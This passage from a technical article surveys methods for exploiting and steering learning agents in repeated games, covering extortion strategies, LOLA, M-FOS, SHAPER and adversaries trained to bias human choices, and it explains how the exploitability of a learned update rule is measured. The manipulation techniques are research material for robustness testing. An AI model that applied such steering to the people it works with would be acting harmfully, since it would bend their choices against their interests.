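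*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same 43 programs to test newer models from Google. In one approach, Gemma 3 predicted each move, as Chinchilla had. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote complete programs before play began. It started from a simple program and, in each of 20 steps, tried to write one that would beat an equilibrium mix of the earlier ones. The researchers then tested the final mix against the 43 programs, which were not used in this process.

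| Approach | Average return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) predicts each move | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemini sees code from up to five opponents and can revise its program | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemini with AlphaEvolve, which searches over many program variants | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Gemini gets one attempt and no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| IMPALA trains neural networks instead of writing programs | −108.9 | 423.2 |

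None of these came close to Greenberg on either score. Both language models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

AlphaEvolve had the smallest loss but earned much less than the other language-model approaches. Hennes and colleagues attribute the lower earnings to the training process, in which weak programs gradually drop out of the equilibrium mix, leaving less and less reward for learning to exploit them. With no information about its opponents, Gemini still produced programs with a respectable average return, but that average almost entirely hides a 614-point loss to one of the 43 programs.

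The best single program Gemini wrote averaged 238 points, which would put it between Iocaine Powder and PhasenBott. It combines 32 predictors and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. One predictor assumes the opponent is using whichever method currently works best for the program, works out what that method would predict, and plays accordingly. The fourth row of the Iocaine Powder table shows the same reasoning.

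The program uses randomness only for its first move, to break ties, and when it has no prediction. Its code is published, so an opponent that ran a copy alongside the match could probably predict most of its moves. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead uses a prompting method to make a language model's choices vary. Against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, the model's average score stayed close to zero. The model couldn't see the match history, so it couldn't exploit its opponents either.

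## Opponents built to steer a reinforcement learner

Testers usually have to build their own opponent if they want one that teaches the learner bad habits instead of just predicting its moves. How they build it depends on how much they know about the learner.

### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The idea goes back to Press and Dyson's 2012 discovery about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they found strategies that depend only on the previous round but force the two players' average payoffs into a fixed linear relationship. In an extortion strategy, that relationship favours the player using it.

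With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 otherwise), a player can make its gain over mutual defection three times as large as its opponent's by following these rules:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
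| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always defects, both players end up with 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner averages 3.73. Full cooperation is the opponent's best response, so a learner that keeps improving its own payoff moves towards the outcome that is best for the extortioner.

The extortioner doesn't need to know how the learner learns, but extortion works only if the learner discovers that cooperating now brings more cooperation later. Follow the leader would always defect, because it compares actions while holding the opponent's moves constant and so would never discover this.

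People can give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Controlling a Q-learner with full knowledge

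An extortioner plays the same strategy against everyone. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) instead calculated the best play against one learning rule. Their exploiter knows the payoffs, the rule and all its settings, and it sees every action.

The learner uses a simple form of Q-learning that ignores what happened in the previous round. It keeps one value for each of its actions, starting at zero. After playing action b and receiving payoff u, it updates that action's value and leaves the others alone:

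$$q(b) \leftarrow q(b) + \alpha\,\bigl(u - q(b)\bigr).$$

The researchers set α = 0.05, so each update moves the value 5% of the way towards the latest payoff. The learner then chooses each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{q(b)/\tau}$, where $q(b)$ is the action's value and τ = 0.01. If one action's value is 0.05 higher than another's, the learner is about 148 times as likely to choose it.

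These values determine how the learner will behave, so the exploiter can forget the rest of the history. It can also track them exactly by running the same updates itself. Arslantas and colleagues treat the values as the state of a system that the exploiter controls. If $W(q)$ is the most the exploiter can earn from state q onwards, then

$$W(q) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{b}\bigl[u_E(a,b) + \gamma\, W(q')\bigr],$$

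where $q'$ is the learner's state after the round and γ, set to 0.8, is how much the exploiter values a payoff one round later. The second term is why the exploiter may accept a poor payoff now to move the learner somewhere more profitable. To solve the equation, the researchers divide the range of each value into 100 intervals (20 when there are two Q-learners) and repeatedly recalculate what each state is worth.

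When two Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, both cooperated about 95% of the time. When the exploiter replaced one of them, it pushed the other to cooperate while defecting itself. Cooperation fell to 60%, and the exploiter earned a payoff of 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 for a Q-learner in the same position. In a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions per player, the payoff rose from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

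The exploiter could also help the learners. In a three-player game where it shared the interests of two Q-learners, everyone's average rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When its interests conflicted with theirs, the exploiter's average improved from −0.1470 to −0.0810 and each Q-learner's fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810.

These gains are hard to convert into exploitability scores because they are measured against a Q-learner's earnings, and the paper doesn't give the value of the zero-sum game. Also, with a discount factor γ of 0.8, almost 90% of the weight falls on the first ten rounds, so the figures describe an exploiter that mostly values early rewards rather than one that plans for a long lifetime.

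The solutions are also approximate. Arslantas and colleagues prove a limit on the error from dividing the values into intervals, but with their Prisoner's Dilemma settings this limit is at least seven times the largest possible total payoff. Another experiment suggests some error did occur. Two exploiters with opposite interests played alongside a Q-learner, and one averaged −0.5092, worse than the −0.4995 an ordinary Q-learner had averaged in its place. An exact solution would have done at least as well as the ordinary Q-learner, since the exploiter could have copied it.

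A finer grid would reduce the error but quickly becomes impractical. With 100 intervals per value, a learner with two actions has 10,000 states, one with four has 100 million and one with ten has 10<sup>20</sup>. A neural network, with thousands of parameters or more, would have far too many states for a grid.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, avoid listing the learner's states by looking only one update ahead. Their method, LOLA, assumes the other player is a naive learner, meaning one that changes its policy in whichever direction currently raises its own payoff fastest.

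Let $\theta_E$ and $\theta_L$ be the parameters of the exploiter's and the learner's policies, and let $V_E$ and $V_L$ be their expected payoffs. The learner's next step will be $\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_L} V_L$. LOLA tries to improve the payoff it will get after that step, which leads to this update:

$$\Delta\theta_E = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_E} V_E \;+\; \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_L} V_E\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_E}\nabla_{\theta_L} V_L.$$

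- $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_E} V_E$ is the step a naive learner would take in the exploiter's place.
- $\nabla_{\theta_L} V_E$ measures how much each change in the learner's policy would help or hurt the exploiter.
- $\nabla_{\theta_E}\nabla_{\theta_L} V_L$ measures how a change in the exploiter's policy would redirect the learner's next step.
- δ and η are the sizes of the exploiter's and the learner's steps.

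In Chicken, the extra term can reverse the direction of a learner's update. Suppose each driver's only parameter is the chance of going straight, and both are at 50%. With the payoffs used earlier, a naive learner's payoff changes at a rate of −2.5 as it goes straight more often, so it starts to swerve more. For LOLA, the second term adds 31.5η. If η is 0.1, the total is −2.5 + 3.15 = 0.65, so LOLA goes straight more often. This causes more crashes now, but the crashes push the other driver towards swerving.

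Foerster and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player's policy depends on the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA player replaced one of them, it averaged −1.28 and the remaining naive learner averaged −1.54, so both gained. Two LOLA players averaged −1.04 each and usually learned tit-for-tat.

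LOLA requires the learner's payoffs and policy parameters, and it accounts for only the next update. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the other player's behaviour. They used the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins in two colours. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. When pairs of LOLA players had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% for pairs that estimated the parameters.

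The researchers also tested whether a more sophisticated opponent could exploit LOLA. Their opponent anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one, and it earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that another LOLA player would have earned. They found this encouraging but warned that an opponent using a broader search might succeed.

### Learning to steer from experience

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters by trial and error, without giving them the learner's update rule. Their method, M-FOS, treats the learner's lifetime as a larger game in which each move is a policy that the exploiter uses for one episode, the stretch of play between two of the learner's updates. The state of the larger game is both players' policies from the previous episode, and the reward is the exploiter's payoff in the current one. An exploiter trained to maximise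 the total reward can learn to accept lower payoffs in early episodes to get higher ones later.

In the simplest games, M-FOS still receives the learner's policy as input. That policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the Coin Game, the learner is a neural network, and M-FOS receives only what happened in past episodes.

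M-FOS uses one policy to choose how to play and another to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, combined them into SHAPER, a single neural network with a memory that carries over from one episode to the next. They trained it as follows:

1. They create a new naive learner and clear SHAPER's memory.
2. The two play one episode. The learner's policy stays fixed, while SHAPER updates its memory after every move.
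3. The learner updates its policy using what happened in the episode. SHAPER keeps its memory, and its network weights don't change.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the learner's lifetime ends, and the researchers add up SHAPER's payoffs.
5. They adjust SHAPER's weights to increase this total and start again with a new learner. To find a good adjustment, they try many small random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that earned more.

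After training, the researchers freeze SHAPER's weights and test it against learners it wasn't trained against. It can still adapt during a lifetime because its memory keeps changing.

| Game | Exploiter | Exploiter's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Payoff when both are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
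| Prisoner's Dilemma | SHAPER | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Matching pennies | M-FOS | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | SHAPER | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Coin Game | M-FOS | 44.26 | −24.62 | 4.25 |
| Coin Game | SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |

The two sets of Coin Game scores use different scales and the learners differ between papers, so the table doesn't show that SHAPER is always the stronger exploiter. But Khan and colleagues ran M-FOS in their own set-up, where it earned −0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.8 in matching pennies, slightly less than SHAPER in both.

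SHAPER's result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is close to the worst possible for the learner, which could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. The learner also scored below −2 against M-FOS. No fixed extortion strategy could push a learner that had found its best response below that score. Lu and colleagues explain that M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner changed its policy in small steps, so it was always still adapting to a strategy M-FOS had already dropped.

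When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that always played a best response to M-FOS's next policy, switching no longer helped. M-FOS learned something close to a Press and Dyson extortion strategy on its own and averaged −0.71.

### How the training method changes the verdict

M-FOS also exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, but not when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS earned −0.73 with the genetic algorithm, while LOLA earned −2.09. With PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02, roughly the score for mutual cooperation. A tester who had tried only PPO could have concluded, as Foerster and colleagues tentatively did, that LOLA was hard to exploit. Against a naive learner, M-FOS did better with PPO, earning −0.51 compared with about −0.75 with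 the genetic algorithm.

M-FOS also failed at first to find a winning strategy against LOLA in Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version of the game, a driver who swerves loses 1 to one who goes straight, and each driver loses 100 if they crash. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, which all but forces its opponent to swerve. M-FOS lost by −0.94 to 0.87 when it started from a random policy, but won by 0.5 to −1.5 when the researchers let it choose its opening policy as well. When two LOLA players faced each other, both tended to go straight, and they averaged −85.96.

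An exploiter can also win with little steering. In matching pennies, the learner's policy stays fixed during an episode, so if the episode is long enough, an exploiter can work out the policy and beat it before the next update. Khan and colleagues tested this by clearing SHAPER's memory between episodes. Its payoff fell from 0.5 to zero when episodes lasted two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100. SHAPER could therefore score well in long episodes without remembering how the learner had changed, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an exploiter planned across updates.

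In another test, the learner stopped updating after two episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. SHAPER detected this and switched to exploiting whatever fixed policy the learner had. It scored −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across episodes.

The Coin Game is a particularly poor test of long-term influence. Khan and colleagues found that a practised player could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, leaving the beginner nothing to learn from. They therefore ran a *frozen control*, a repeat of the test with one side's policy held fixed. An ordinary trained player, with its learning switched off, replaced SHAPER. It earned 0.70 and the learner earned −0.30, so skill at collecting coins doesn't explain SHAPER's 4.63. But the Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose policy stays the same throughout the learner's lifetime, did better than SHAPER, earning 5.44 to the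 learner's −4.17. It didn't need memory because the positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just taken what. In matching pennies, which offers no such clues, the same method earned nothing.

Training an exploiter to maximise its own payoff doesn't always produce exploitation. Khan and colleagues also used a larger grid game in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma when they meet. Early on, SHAPER picked up most of the defect tokens, so the learner mainly got to practise cooperating. SHAPER ended up with 22.44 per episode and the learner with 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes a similar contrast for M-FOS, which commonly learns to exploit naive learners but learns to reciprocate when it trains against another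 M-FOS agent. (The next section covers exploiters trained to score a learned update rule, and a later one covers the shaping of language models.)

### Training on a stand-in for the real learner

M-FOS and SHAPER need a fresh copy of the learner for every training run. An attacker may not have one, and a human learner can't be reset between runs. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided this problem by training the adversary against a model of the learner. They fitted a neural network to records of ordinary behaviour to predict each choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then froze the network, trained an adversary to steer it, and used that adversary on the real learner.

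In the first task, the learner repeatedly chooses between two options and finds out whether its choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decides whether each option will give a reward. It tries to make the learner choose a target option as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the whole task.

| Real learner | Records used to fit the model | Target chosen by the model | Target chosen by the real learner |
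|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 1,000 simulated learners | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| People | 484 participants | 76.4% | 70% (157 new participants) |

The adversary in the Q-learning experiment had no information that its target was a Q-learner, yet its result was similar to what earlier researchers had achieved with an adversary designed around the Q-learning rule.

The adversary worked mainly by wasting the other option's rewards. In simulated runs of 100 choices against Q-learners, it gave the target a few early rewards and the other option none, which kept the learner's chance of choosing the target at around 70% to 80%. Towards the end, it assigned the other option's 25 rewards at moments when the learner would probably choose the target and miss them. It also rewarded the target more often then, to offset any of those rewards that the learner did collect.

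During the experiment with people, the model ran alongside each participant, using their real choices to give the adversary an up-to-date estimate of their learning. Even with this estimate, the adversary moved people's choices only 20 percentage points above an even split, about a quarter less than the 26.4 points it had achieved against the model.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain the gap. The adversary may also create patterns of reward that are rare or absent in the original records, and the model may predict poorly for those patterns. An adversary trained on a flawed model can learn to exploit the flaws, which inflates its score against that model. The 70% result isn't inflated in this way because it comes from real people, but a more accurate model might have produced a stronger adversary.

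The same approach worked in two other tasks, one where people had to withhold a response and one where they exchanged money with a partner. In the exchange task, the researchers also trained an adversary to make the outcome fair. *Attractor Inversion* later used much smaller models, with four internal units, to examine how such adversaries work. It found that they change the preference towards which the learner drifts, rather than manipulating choices one at a time. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applied similar choice and trust tasks to language models.

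### Exploiting leaked exploration noise

An exploiter can sometimes steer a learner without planning ahead or training. Many learners improve by making small random changes to their actions and observing the results. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows how an opponent can exploit this if it gets even a rough idea of the changes before it acts.

In their model, each player chooses quantities, such as how much of a shared resource to use, and tries to minimise a cost. In every round, the learner makes a small random change to its current choice and observes the resulting cost. It then moves in the direction of that change if the cost is low, and in the opposite direction if the cost is high. The other player's actions also affect the cost, but their effect averages out as long as they are unrelated to the learner's random changes.

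Now suppose the exploiter increases its own use whenever the learner tries an increase, and cuts it whenever the learner tries a cut. If the exploiter's use raises the learner's cost, increases will look worse to the learner than they really are. The learner attributes the exploiter's effect to its own change and cuts back. On average, its estimate of how its cost $J_L$ responds to its action $x_L$ becomes

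$$\nabla_{x_L} J_L + c\,\Gamma^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_E} J_L,$$

plus a small error that would be there anyway. Here $x_E$ is the exploiter's action, c is how strongly the exploiter reacts to the leaked signal, and Γ measures how closely that signal follows the learner's random changes. Making the random changes smaller doesn't remove the bias, because the exploiter scales its reaction down to match. Noisy or intermittent signals still work, and missing a quarter of them simply reduces Γ by a quarter.

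Tang and colleagues simulated two players dividing their demand between two shared resources. The exploiter received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds, with c set to 0.8. The learner's demand for each resource fell by 28%, and the exploiter's long-run cost fell by about 1.15, from −8.11 to −9.26 (costs are negative because they include the benefits of using the resources). The learner's cost, calculated from the published cost functions, rose by about 0.77.

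If the exploiter had made its best fixed commitment and the learner had responded optimally, the exploiter's cost would have been about −8.93, the Stackelberg value. The exploiter's actual cost was about 0.3 lower, ignoring the small cost of the random changes, because the learner was no longer responding to its true incentives.

The attack works only if each player's cost depends on the other's action. The exploiter can't increase c indefinitely, because beyond a certain point the proof that play settles down no longer applies. The attack also fails if the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the change the learner actually makes. In the simulations, play returned to near the ordinary equilibrium when the signal arrived one round late, or when the learner privately reversed its random change half the time after the leak or drew a new one. These last two defences depend on the new randomness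 staying secret, so they would not stop an opponent that could predict the random numbers, as Nostradamus did.

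## An exploitability score for a learned update rule

The exploiters in the previous section show that an opponent can steer particular learners, but their payoffs come from different set-ups and don't provide a common measure. Lee and colleagues calculate a score that closely follows the definition of exploitability for a learning rule. They apply it to DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), a rule they obtained by training a neural network instead of designing it by hand.

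### How DUOS learns

DUOS plays two-action games in matches of 20 rounds. Its policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After every match, a small neural network called the meta-network receives a summary of how often each of these five situations came up, how often the opponent chose each action in it, and DUOS's probability and average payoff there. The meta-network also has DUOS's payoff table and a memory of earlier matches, but it never receives the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

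The meta-network then outputs a change to each probability, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). Each change is smaller than 1, so one match can move a 50% probability no further than 27% or 73%. A second small network holds the policy and adjusts to fit the new probabilities.

Lee and colleagues trained the meta-network to maximise DUOS's payoff over lifetimes of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training weight was on games against a copy of DUOS, 40% on those against naive learners, and the remaining 20% on those against opponents that almost always play the same action. After training, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, so the learning rule no longer changes. The policy still starts at random in each lifetime and changes after every match.

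### The fresh-exploiter protocol

To score a finished rule, Lee and colleagues train a new opponent against it:

1. They freeze the meta-network and let DUOS's policy keep changing as usual.
2. They create an exploiter, a neural network with 1,605 parameters. Before each match, it receives DUOS's current policy, its own previous policy and the fraction of the lifetime that has passed. It outputs the five probabilities it will use in that match.
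3. They train the exploiter for 300 iterations. In each one, they try small random changes to its parameters and move towards those that earn it more over 100-match lifetimes.
4. They measure its average payoff over 1,024 new lifetimes.
5. They subtract what the reference strategy (a fair coin in matching pennies, tit-for-tat in the other games) earns against the same rule.

In symbols, the estimated exploitability of a rule $L$ is

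$$\widehat{\mathrm{Expl}}(L)=\sum_{k=0}^{100} w_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_k^{\mathrm{exploiter}}\right]-\sum_{k=0}^{100} w_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_k^{\mathrm{reference}}\right].$$

Here $V_k$ is the payoff per round against DUOS's policy after k updates, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. The researchers calculate each $V_k$ exactly from the two players' policies, so luck in individual rounds affects the score only through what DUOS learns from them.

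The weights favour early matches because the score averages the mean payoffs over horizons of 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. The starting policy and the next ten carry 44% of the total weight, while the last 50 carry 12%. An exploiter that spent half a lifetime preparing the learner and then took large profits would therefore score poorly. This weighting makes sense for an agent that will probably meet each opponent only briefly, but it could understate the danger to one that deals with the same counterpart for years.

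### Training against a growing set of exploiters

Lee and colleagues use the score to test whether training against exploiters makes DUOS harder to exploit. Their training method is based on policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO to stop agents from overfitting to the partners they trained with. On a small laser tag map, pairs of agents that had learned together averaged 30.44 points, but agents from separate runs of the same training averaged 20.03 when paired.

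PSRO keeps a growing collection of policies for each player. In each round, it computes a mix of each player's existing policies, trains a new policy for each player to do well against the other's mix, and adds it to that player's collection. An older method called double oracle does the same with exact best responses and equilibrium mixes. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. With only these two moves, paper always wins or ties, so both now play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once both add scissors, they reach the equilibrium of the full game, in which they play each move a third of the time.

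In the version for DUOS, the collection contains exploiters and earlier versions of the rule. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers freeze the current rule and train a new exploiter against it for 150 iterations.
2. They measure how well every earlier version of the rule does against every exploiter so far.
3. They find the mix of exploiters that does the most to limit the payoff of the best earlier version.
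4. They train the rule for another 200 steps. Exploiters from this mix make up 30% of its opponents, and the rest are copies of DUOS, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

After six rounds, they keep the latest version of the rule and score it with a fresh exploiter. They need a fresh one because the rule has changed since the last exploiter trained against it.

| Game | Runs | Exploitability before | Exploitability after | Change (95% interval) | Runs that improved |
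|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) | 10 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) | 3 |

In matching pennies, the reference is zero, so the scores are the exploiter's winnings per round. They correspond to winning about 69% of rounds before PSRO and 57% after. There are ten runs because the researchers trained separate rules for the matcher and its opponent, with five random seeds each.

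In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the interval includes zero, so the training may have made no difference. There was less exploitability to remove, since 0.106 is about 2% of that game's payoff range, compared with 19% for 0.376 in matching pennies. The exploiters were also trained to maximise their own payoffs, but the researchers chose the mix by how much it hurt DUOS, and these goals match only in a zero-sum game.

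The improvement in matching pennies extended to other kinds of exploiters that weren't used in training. In a separate tournament, the original rule lost an average of 0.01 to 0.10 per round to M-FOS, SHAPER and a version of M-FOS that sees only past moves. After PSRO, DUOS won 0.01 to 0.06 per round from each of them.

However, PSRO may not account for all of the improvement. The original rule had trained for 800 steps, and the six rounds added another 1,200 with the exploiters and a wider range of naive learners and fixed strategies. Comparing the result with a rule that got the same extra training without exploiters would show how much the exploiters contributed.

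In matching pennies, as in rock-paper-scissors, the fixed set of opponents did not expose a weakness in DUOS. After PSRO, none of the six other entrants won anything from DUOS on average, so its within-population exploitability was about zero, but the fresh exploiter won 0.144 per round. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament lasted 50 matches and weighted them equally.

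### Why more rounds may not be enough

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it can make a player more exploitable along the way. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Its published figures fit a game in which B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A and C tie. A player who starts with only A can lose at most 1. After one round, the player has A and B, and the equilibrium of that smaller game is always to play B, which loses 2 to C. If training stopped there, the player would be twice as exploitable as at the start.

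McAleer and colleagues avoid this by choosing the mix with the best worst-case result against all possible opponents, including those not yet in the collection. In the example, this mix plays A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and it loses at most 2/3. With exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next.

Convergence can also be very slow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that any method that chooses its mixes using only the payoffs among policies already in the collection will, in some games, either never reach an equilibrium or have to add every strategy first. This can happen even in games that a better-informed method would solve in a few rounds.

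DUOS has even weaker guarantees because its exploiters are only approximate best responses, the space of possible learning rules is enormous, and Lee and colleagues deploy the last version of the rule instead of a mix of versions. Six rounds clearly helped in matching pennies, but a seventh isn't guaranteed to help.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PSRO and a related method, league training, made agents in a fighting game more robust. Human players could still beat these agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks.

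### A higher payoff and a higher score in Chicken

DUOS's results in Chicken show that a less exploitable rule isn't always better. In Lee and colleagues' version of the game, two drivers earn 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both earn nothing. The researchers compared a rule trained on Chicken with one trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma by entering each in the same tournament against five other methods.

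| Measure | Trained on Chicken | Trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average tournament payoff | 2.105 | 1.810 |
| Tournament rank (of 6) | 3 | 1 |
| Payoff against M-FOS | 0.979 | 0.108 |
| M-FOS's payoff | 3.872 | 0.303 |
| Payoff against a copy of itself | 2.903 | 2.920 |
| Exploitability | 0.885 | 0.020 |

The rule trained on Chicken learned to swerve when its opponent kept going straight. The other rule did not swerve, so it and M-FOS mostly crashed. By the exploitability score, this second rule is far safer, but it earned only about a ninth as much against M-FOS as the first. It ranked better because it lowered its rivals' payoffs more than its own.

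Stubbornness would raise the agent's earnings if it led opponents to swerve. It didn't lead M-FOS to swerve, perhaps because M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, which give way. For this set of opponents, an owner who cares about the agent's earnings would therefore prefer the rule with the worse exploitability score. The stubborn rule might do better against opponents that learn to avoid crashes.

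The score also depends heavily on the choice of reference. With these payoffs, the Stackelberg value is 4, the highest payoff in the game, so no rule could have a positive exploitability if that value were the reference. The score of 0.885 is positive only because the reference is tit-for-tat, which can't have earned more than 3.115 against the same rule.

Using tit-for-tat as the reference also makes changes in the score harder to interpret. A rule's score can fall because the exploiter earns less or because tit-for-tat earns more, and the published figures give only the difference. Reporting the two payoffs separately would remove this ambiguity.

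The trade-off doesn't appear in every game. In the Stag Hunt, the rule trained on that game earned more than the one trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma (3.667 compared with 3.415), and its exploitability was no higher (0.022 compared with 0.035).

Exploitability can help agents learn to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the fresh-exploiter protocol. The agents in the test learn within a single 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma by adapting their play to earlier rounds, while their weights stay fixed. The researchers first trained an agent against many random strategies until it could recognise an opponent's strategy and switch to the best response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first one, pushing it to cooperate on unfair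 terms.

When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned extortion and let them continue training, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents also ended up cooperating when they trained against a mixture of random strategies and other learners, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner or were told who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to extortion helped lead the agents to cooperate. If so, training that removes all exploitability might also remove a route to cooperation.

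### Holding the final policy fixed

DUOS can exploit an opponent as well as learn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 3.96 per round against a naive learner over 50 matches, while the naive learner averaged 0.90. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. DUOS had not trained against this learner, whose steps were at least 2.5 times as large as those of any naive learner in training.

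DUOS might have achieved this by finding a single policy that makes cooperation the learner's best response, as an extortion strategy does. Or it might have changed its policy along the way, first encouraging cooperation and then taking advantage of it. Lee and colleagues tested this with a frozen control, in which they restarted the same learner from the same first policy but had it face DUOS's final policy in every match.

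| Measure | DUOS keeps changing | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff in the last match | 4.387 | 1.371 |
| DUOS's average payoff over the lifetime | 3.961 | 1.421 |
| Learner's average payoff over the lifetime | 0.900 | 1.145 |

The final policy doesn't produce the cooperation by itself. A learner that faces this policy from the start mostly learns to defect, which also leaves the learner better off over its lifetime. The difference was in the same direction for all five training seeds.

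This is strong evidence that the sequence of policies matters, but it doesn't show that DUOS adapts the sequence to each learner. A fixed schedule that rewards cooperation for the first 20 matches and then defects might produce the same pattern. A tester could check this by recording DUOS's policies in one lifetime and replaying them against a different learner. If the replay worked just as well, DUOS would be playing a fixed sequence rather than responding to its opponent. An intermediate policy held fixed throughout might also do better than the final one.

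### How far the score depends on the exploiter

The exploiter receives DUOS's exact policy after each update, before choosing its own policy. Few real opponents would have that information. Even M-FOS, which has unusual access in the tournament, gets only the policy DUOS used in the previous match. An opponent that sees only moves has to estimate the policy from 20 rounds spread over five situations, and by then DUOS has updated again.

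Like SHAPER in long episodes, an exploiter with this access can win at matching pennies without steering the learner, by showing whichever side beats DUOS's current policy in each situation. Each lifetime starts from a random policy, and by a rough calculation this approach wins about 0.35 per round in the first match. That match has 4% of the weight, so these wins account for about 0.014 of the final score of 0.144. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from steering. Training a second exploiter to maximise only its payoff in the current match would separate the gains from steering from the gains from beating the current policy.

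Greater access still helps in finding weaknesses. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against fixed agents in a simulated football game. Attackers that could see the activity inside the target's neural network did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. Casper and colleagues point out that this favours defenders, since developers usually have such access to their own agents and attackers usually don't. A developer looking for the worst case should therefore give the exploiter as much information as possible. Because the score may then be higher than an outside opponent could achieve, it would help to report a second score for an exploiter that sees only the moves.

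The exploiter's limitations push the score in the opposite direction. It sees DUOS's policy but not the meta-network's memory of earlier matches, which also affects how DUOS updates. It chooses one set of five probabilities for an entire match, so it can't adjust partway through to influence the statistics DUOS learns from. It is also a very small network, and each score comes from a single training run. A larger exploiter or a different training method might win more, as M-FOS did against LOLA when the researchers switched algorithms.

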